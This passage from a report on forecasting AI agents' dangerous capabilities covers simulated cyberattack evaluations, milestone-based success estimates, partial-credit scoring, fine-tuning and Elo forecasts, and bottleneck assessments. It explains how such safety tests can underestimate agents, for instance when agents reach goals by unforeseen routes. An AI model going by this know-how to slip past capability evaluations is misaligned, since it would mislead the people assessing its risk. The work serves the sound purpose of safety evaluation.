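In April 2026, Mythos Preview also failed a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. The AI Security Institute cautioned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck earlier, in the ordinary office network. A month later, the newer version completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

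Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, built tasks that separate these two kinds of failure. To test whether an agent can retain and reuse what it finds, one task requires it to discover a piece of information on a simulated network, carry out a series of other actions, and then use the information again. The researchers set milestones along the way and credited each one only if evidence for it had appeared in what the agent saw.

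At first, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in only 5 of 15 attempts, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 15. Flash's low score seems to reflect trouble finding information more than trouble reusing it. In nine of its ten failures, Flash never found the information it needed, and it succeeded in five of the six attempts where it did.

Transcripts suggested that Flash was confusing two kinds of network service. To test this, Shao and colleagues generated 92 new versions of the task, and ran each one with a short hint about the services, with an irrelevant message of the same length, and with no message. They later repeated the experiment with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, without changing anything else:

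| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Found the information, irrelevant message | 65.5% | 98.9% |
| Found the information, with hint | 95.4% | 79.1% |
| Completed the task, irrelevant message | 64.4% | 44.0% |
| Completed the task, with hint | 94.3% | 30.8% |
| Completed the task after finding the information, all conditions | 97.6% | 36.1% |

Most of the older model's failures came from not finding the information. The hint prevented most of these, and the completion rate rose by nearly the same amount. The newer model almost always found the information without the hint, and did so less often with it. Most of its failures came later in the task. Without the hint, the rate of finding the information rose from 66% for the older model to 99% for the newer one, while success on the whole task fell from 64% to 44%.

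This is a problem for anyone who tracks only the component that currently limits a task. A tester who had correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash's weak component, and then saw a newer model do it almost perfectly, would have expected nearly every attempt to succeed. The later components had seemed safe to ignore because Gemini 2.5 Flash did them 98% of the time.

Shao and colleagues don't know why the newer model failed after finding the information, but the test conditions may have contributed. The researchers limited each response to 1,024 tokens and ended an attempt after 12 consecutive formatting errors, and rules that suited one model may have hampered another. If so, incompatibility with the test, rather than a lost skill, would have lowered the completion rate.

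Two of their other tasks show that a test can easily miss the component it is meant to measure. One was meant to reveal how agents react when an action has an unclear result for a second time. In 20 attempts, no agent got a second unclear result, mostly because agents switched to another approach after the first. The other was a memory task, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in four of five attempts at the shorter version and two of five at the longer one. It found the secret it needed to remember in all five of the longer attempts, but three failed at an additional search that the shorter version didn't require.

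### Full completion and partial credit

The largest set of milestone scores comes from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate ordinary computer software. It has 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim with receipts scattered over several accounts. The typical task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and tasks have about 27 milestones on average. The evaluators check the milestones against the final state of the computer, so an agent can reach them in any order.

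*RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that learn by exploring new software, writes out how the two headline scores work. If sᵢ is the share of the credit an agent earns on task i, and there are N tasks, then

partial score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

full completion = (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

The best agent in the original tests, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. The last column below follows from the other two, and gives the average credit on tasks that an agent didn't complete:

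| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Credit on uncompleted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action at a time | 13.9% | 49.1% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one action at a time | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus, one action at a time | 2.8% | 21.5% | 19% |

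Applying the product rule to the averages gives a badly wrong estimate here. If Opus 4.8 reached each of 27 milestones independently 54.8% of the time, it would complete about one task in ten million. It completed one in five because its successes were concentrated in the same tasks. An average partial score doesn't reveal this concentration, since an agent that completes half the tasks and makes no progress on the rest gets the same score as one that does half of every task.

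Agents with higher partial scores generally complete more tasks, but among the stronger agents the partial score predicts completion poorly. GPT-5.5 and both versions of Opus 4.7 have partial scores within one point of each other, but their completion rates range from 13% to 18%. Allowing Opus 4.7 to take several actions at once raised its completion rate by about four points and left its partial score almost unchanged. That difference is only about five tasks, so it may be chance, but an early-warning measure should rise before the completion rate does.

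Later results fall in the same range. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports a full-completion rate of 21.2% and a partial score of 53.3% for an agent with more than a trillion parameters. A smaller version got 18.5% and 48.4%. Its full-completion rate is more than five points higher than GPT-5.5's, though its partial score is slightly lower. Scores from *RSIAgent* aren't directly comparable, because that paper uses only the 82 tasks that need no internet connection.

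Models also completed fewer of the longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed between 20 and 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model in that comparison completed any task that takes people more than 163 minutes, though partial scores on those tasks stayed high.

*OSWorld 2.0* found that agents often failed because they forgot a condition in the instructions, missed a message that arrived while they were working, or guessed when they should have asked the user, and rarely because they couldn't operate the software or write code. They also tended to skip the final check, and spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes. These weaknesses can make an agent miss one milestone in almost any task, which lowers its partial score only slightly but prevents completion. An agent that started to check its work reliably might therefore complete many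 more tasks even if its partial score rose only slightly.

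## Forecasting whole-task success from its parts

Step counts and partial scores show how far an agent gets, but a developer deciding whether to release a model may need to know how likely the model is to complete a dangerous task. If the agent has failed every attempt so far, that probability could be one in a hundred or one in a million. Measuring the task's components might help the developer estimate a success rate too small to observe directly and predict when it will rise.

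### The milestone method

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tackled the small success rates in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). When an agent never completes a task, their milestone method estimates its success rate as follows:

1. Testers divide the task into milestones that the agent must reach in a fixed order.
2. They start the agent from a state in which all the earlier milestones are complete, and record whether it reaches the next one.
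3. They repeat this several times for every milestone, which gives a success rate for each.
4. They multiply the rates.

These are step success rates, so multiplying them doesn't require the milestones to be independent.

Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent has a 10% chance of passing each, so its true success rate on the whole task is 1 in 10,000. A tester who runs the whole task 100 times has a 99% chance of seeing no successes. If the tester instead makes 100 attempts at each milestone and sees 12, 9, 11 and 8 successes, the estimated success rate is 0.12 × 0.09 × 0.11 × 0.08, or about 1 in 10,500. Estimates of this kind are typically off by about 60%. The tester would need about 24,000 complete runs to measure the rate that precisely.

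### How the milestone estimates compared with reality

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tried the method on ten tasks that agents could already complete at least occasionally, which let them check the estimates. The tasks involved running code and solving logic or mathematics problems, and most had two or three milestones. The agents used GPT-4o or, on some easier tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers ran each task 100 times from start to finish and made 100 attempts at each milestone, starting from the agent's own successful attempts at the previous one.

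They marked the complete runs in two ways. Strict marking required the right answer to every milestone, in order, while lenient marking considered only the final answer. These are the five tasks with the largest errors, in either absolute or relative terms:

| Task | Milestone estimate | Actual success, strict marking | Actual success, lenient marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
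| Work out who gave no present | 32% | 38% | 48% |
| Follow a trail of puzzles through folders | 39% | 46% | 79% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 56% | 58% | 91% |
| Analyse a file of food sales | 77% | 73% | 95% |

With strict marking, the actual success rate was within the estimate's margin of error on nine of the ten tasks. This is good evidence that multiplying milestone rates works for real agents when the method's assumptions hold. With lenient marking, the estimates were too low on all ten tasks, and on seven the actual rate was above the method's 97.5% upper confidence limit.

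The agents had found ways to succeed that the milestones didn't allow for. An agent might do the milestones in another order, skip one, or guess an intermediate result. On one problem, the researchers expected the agent to work in kilometres per hour, but it used marathons per hour. Underestimating success is the dangerous kind of error in a safety test. Højmark and colleagues expect this error to get worse as tasks become more complex. Someone debugging a large program, for example, can often start with any of several faults. The method is better suited to a task like setting up a Bitcoin wallet, whose steps are hard to imagine in any order except downloading the software, creating the wallet and generating an address.

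The agent's chance of completing a milestone also depends on the state it starts from. On the program-modification task, only 7 of 100 attempts reached the first milestone, and their solutions were poor. The researchers got the 0.1% estimate of whole-task success by starting the second milestone from those solutions, but got 4.3% when they started it from a human-written solution. These estimates imply that the agent's success rate on the second milestone was about 1% from its own solutions and more than 50% from the human's. The robots described earlier had a similar problem when moving from one skill to the next.

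If an agent never reaches a milestone, Phuong and colleagues use an expert's help to estimate its chance of doing so. Before each action, the agent proposes several options, the testers rank them by the probability the model assigns to each, and the expert picks the first useful one. If that option is ranked number i, the agent's estimated chance of taking the step unaided is 1/(i(i + 1)). This is only 1/2 even when the top option is right, so the overall estimate at least halves with every step, however easy the step is. On a task that only required repeatedly doubling a number, the agent succeeded 96% of the time, but the method's estimate was 0.4%.

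### Keeping or losing progress after a failure

The milestone method estimates the chance of success in one run. A deployed agent might try many times, and its overall chance of success depends heavily on how much progress it loses when it fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) compares the two extremes. Suppose a task has k milestones, the agent passes each with probability p on any attempt, and it makes a total of B attempts at individual milestones.

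If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs k successes in a row. A sequence of k attempts has probability p^k of being all successes, and it could begin at about B different points, so the chance of completing the task is

P ≈ B × p^k

If the agent keeps every milestone it has reached, it needs only k successes anywhere among its attempts. There are about B^k/k! ways to choose k attempts out of B, and the chosen attempts all succeed with probability p^k, so

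P ≈ (Bp)^k / k!

Both formulas require many attempts and a small p. The formula for lost progress also requires Bp^k to be small, and the one for kept progress also requires Bp to be small.

With four milestones, a p of 0.1% and 1,000 attempts, an agent that loses its progress has about a one-in-a-billion chance of finishing, while one that keeps its progress has about a 1.9% chance. The formula gives 4.2% for the second agent because Bp is 1, which is too large for a good approximation. When the chance of finishing is small, doubling the number of attempts doubles that chance for an agent that loses its progress, but multiplies it by about 16 for one that keeps its progress.

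The same test results can therefore support very different claims about safety. In Phuong and colleagues' study, two Gemini models each failed all ten unguided attempts at every milestone of a four-milestone task called "Implement paper". If p were 8.8%, forty failures in forty attempts would have a 2.5% chance of happening, so a tester can rule out any higher value of p with 97.5% confidence. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used this record to calculate how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. They got 10 attempts if the agent keeps its progress after a failure, and 169 if failures erase it, or 185 by a more exact computer-assisted calculation.

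Stronger guarantees require far more failed tests. To show with the same confidence that an agent making a million attempts has at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of completing a four-milestone task, a tester needs about 1,200 failures and no successes if the agent loses its progress each time, or about 16 million if it keeps its progress. Real agents are probably somewhere in between. An agent that has opened an account can usually keep using it, but one that sets off an alarm while breaking into a network may have to start again.

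These guarantees also depend on assumptions that the tests can't check. The agent must have no other route to its goal, and its chance of passing a milestone must never rise above the tested value, whatever has happened before. An agent that learns from its failures would violate the second assumption, as would one whose successes at different milestones share a cause. Suppose an agent can pass the milestones of a two-milestone task only with a leaked password, which works for both and is available 10% of the time. Testing each milestone separately would give a 10% pass rate, and multiplying the two rates would predict 1% success on the whole task, but the agent would complete it 10% of the time.

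### Predicting an ability by fine-tuning smaller models

Milestone tests measure a current agent. To predict when a later model will gain an ability, forecasters need a measurement that already changes from model to model while the end-to-end score is flat. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found one by fine-tuning models, or training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models began to beat guessing at a higher pre-training loss, meaning a lower level of general ability, than models that saw only a few examples in the prompt. With more fine-tuning examples, even weaker models beat guessing.

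They turned this pattern into a forecast:

1. They took checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model from OpenLLaMA, an openly available family. With ordinary prompts, the checkpoints scored about the same as guessing.
2. They fine-tuned the checkpoints on different numbers of examples, D.
3. They fitted a curve for the pre-training loss, E, at which scores start to rise: E = k × (log D)^a + C, where k, a and C are constants chosen to match the data.
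4. They extended the curve down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt, and compared the result with the point at which scores started to rise in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

The predictions were accurate on all four tasks. Snell and colleagues also left out the later checkpoints to measure how far ahead the method worked. On MMLU's exam questions, the first model to show the ability was trained with 4.3 times as much computing power as the most advanced model needed for the forecast. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K's mathematical word problems, 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power used in large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that pace, the method would give 8 to 19 months of warning.

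The standard for accuracy was fairly loose. A prediction counted as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true loss threshold, though most of the final predictions were much closer. The researchers estimate that a fall of 0.15 in the loss separates Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters from a version with 325 billion, so a small error in loss can mean a large error in model size. On GSM8K, three of the checkpoints had just begun to improve, although the method still worked without them.

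Snell and colleagues also tried a harder case, the APPS programming problems, of which the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved only 0.16%. They predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no model to check this with. Even a correct forecast would give only the point where scores start to rise, and a model can pass that point and still get most answers wrong, as GPT-3's results on three-digit addition show.

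Fine-tuning has the advantage that nobody needs to list the task's components. But the researchers don't know why it works. It may bring out a skill the model already has or speed up the formation of a new one. They warn that it may be less effective for agents that must combine many skills. Most of the dangerous tasks people want to forecast require combining skills in this way.

### Predicting agent benchmarks from other scores

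Pimpale and colleagues tried to predict how well agents would do from a general measure of ability. They used Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the one they prefer. They fitted a straight line to the best ratings over time, then an S-shaped curve for how each benchmark score depends on the rating:

Elo = c × date + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × Elo + b)))

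When fitted to older models, the method predicted newer models' scores on six benchmarks with a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predictions made directly from release dates. But some of these tests covered only two months ahead.

In February 2025 they published forecasts for January 2026 on three agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, which consists of faults in real software, Cybench, which uses hacking competitions, and RE-Bench, which covers machine-learning research and gives human experts a score of 1. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the best results at the end of 2025, along with the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people:

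| Benchmark | Forecast from Elo | Median human forecast | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The Elo forecast was slightly too high for SWE-bench Verified and much too low for the other two benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues had expected agents to match human experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, but agents did so about a year earlier. Their 95% range, August 2025 to May 2033, included the actual date but was too wide to be much use for planning. (The RE-Bench score of 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's on five of the seven tasks.)

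Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because the method did not account for new models trained to reason at length before answering. The software around a model also makes a big difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple agent program they wrote, and 62% with the best public one. The forecasts of 87% and 66% assume well-developed software, and with the simple program they were 54% and 55%. The RE-Bench forecast relied on data from METR, which had made little effort to get the best performance from the models.

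These results don't show whether anyone can predict a jump from near zero, because agents were already well above zero on all three benchmarks when people made the forecasts. They scored 35% on Cybench, at least 55% on SWE-bench Verified and 0.6 on RE-Bench. If every model had scored zero, S-shaped curves that started to rise at any later date would have fitted the data equally well. Forecasting a benchmark's average is also easier than forecasting one task. Pimpale and colleagues cite Owen (2024), who could predict average performance on BIG-bench from training compute, but not performance on individual tasks.

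### Bottleneck assessments and threat simulations

AI developers use both component and end-to-end tests to decide whether a model is dangerous. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes both. A bottleneck assessment tests a specific capability that experts say is necessary to cause serious harm. For instance, if novices can't make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills, testers check whether the model can guide them through laboratory procedures. A threat simulation covers a large part of the scenario from start to finish. Testers might compare how often novices with and without the model succeed at a safe version of the main steps.

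Developers can often begin by comparing a new model with models they already consider safe. If the new model is more capable, they look for a bottleneck that it can't overcome. If they find none, they may add safeguards as a precaution or run a threat simulation, which takes far more time and money than the comparison. These stages may overlap.

A bottleneck assessment requires much less than the milestone method. As with *RepliBench*, it aims only to show that the model lacks something the scenario requires, so the developer doesn't need a complete list of components or an estimate of whole-task success.

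The hard part is choosing the score at which a bottleneck counts as overcome. Developers often use human experts' performance as the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that threat simulations can also help, by showing which scores on the bottleneck tests go with success in a realistic setting. This would give a forecast the direct link it needs between component and end-to-end results. But simulations are so expensive that a developer will probably have only a few results from which to estimate the relationship.

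Bottleneck assessments can fail if experts pick the wrong bottleneck or if better tools arrive after the test. They also usually examine one model at a time. Suppose a plan has two independent parts, and one model succeeds at them 90% and 10% of the time, while another succeeds 10% and 90% of the time. Either model alone completes the plan 9% of the time, but someone who uses each model for its stronger part succeeds 81% of the time. Threat simulations can make the task too easy by supplying the laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to find, and simulations with few participants can miss a real effect.

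### When a component forecast can be trusted

A success rate calculated from milestones is credible if every likely route to success passes through those milestones and the agent starts each one from a state it could have reached by itself. Testers can check the calculation on an easier version of the task, which the agent completes often enough for them to measure its success rate directly. If the product of the milestone rates matches the measured rate there, the same calculation deserves more confidence on the hard version. The check isn't conclusive, because the hard version may offer other routes or need an extra skill.

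The test should also give the agent the same resources it will have in use, including the same chances to retry. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast the best models appear to improve. A forecaster who extends a trend measured under a low limit may therefore be wrong about when agents with a higher limit will succeed at the whole task, even if every score is accurate.

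Predicting when an ability will appear also requires the relationship between the component and the whole task to stay the same from one model to the next. Forecasters can learn that relationship only from earlier models that already have the ability, or from a similar ability that has already appeared. Snell and colleagues could check their forecasts on larger models from the same family, and the precursor forecasts described earlier relied on dozens of nearly identical small models. A change in training methods can break the relationship, as the arrival of reasoning models probably did for the Elo forecasts. Before relying on a method, a developer can test whether it would have predicted the latest model's results from those of earlier models.

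Forecasters also need to predict failure rates accurately. If they expect a 98% success rate on each step of a 32-step task and the actual rate is 96%, the failure rate is double what they expected, and the model completes the task 27% of the time instead of 52%. If the failure rate halves every year, the model will reach the predicted level a year late.
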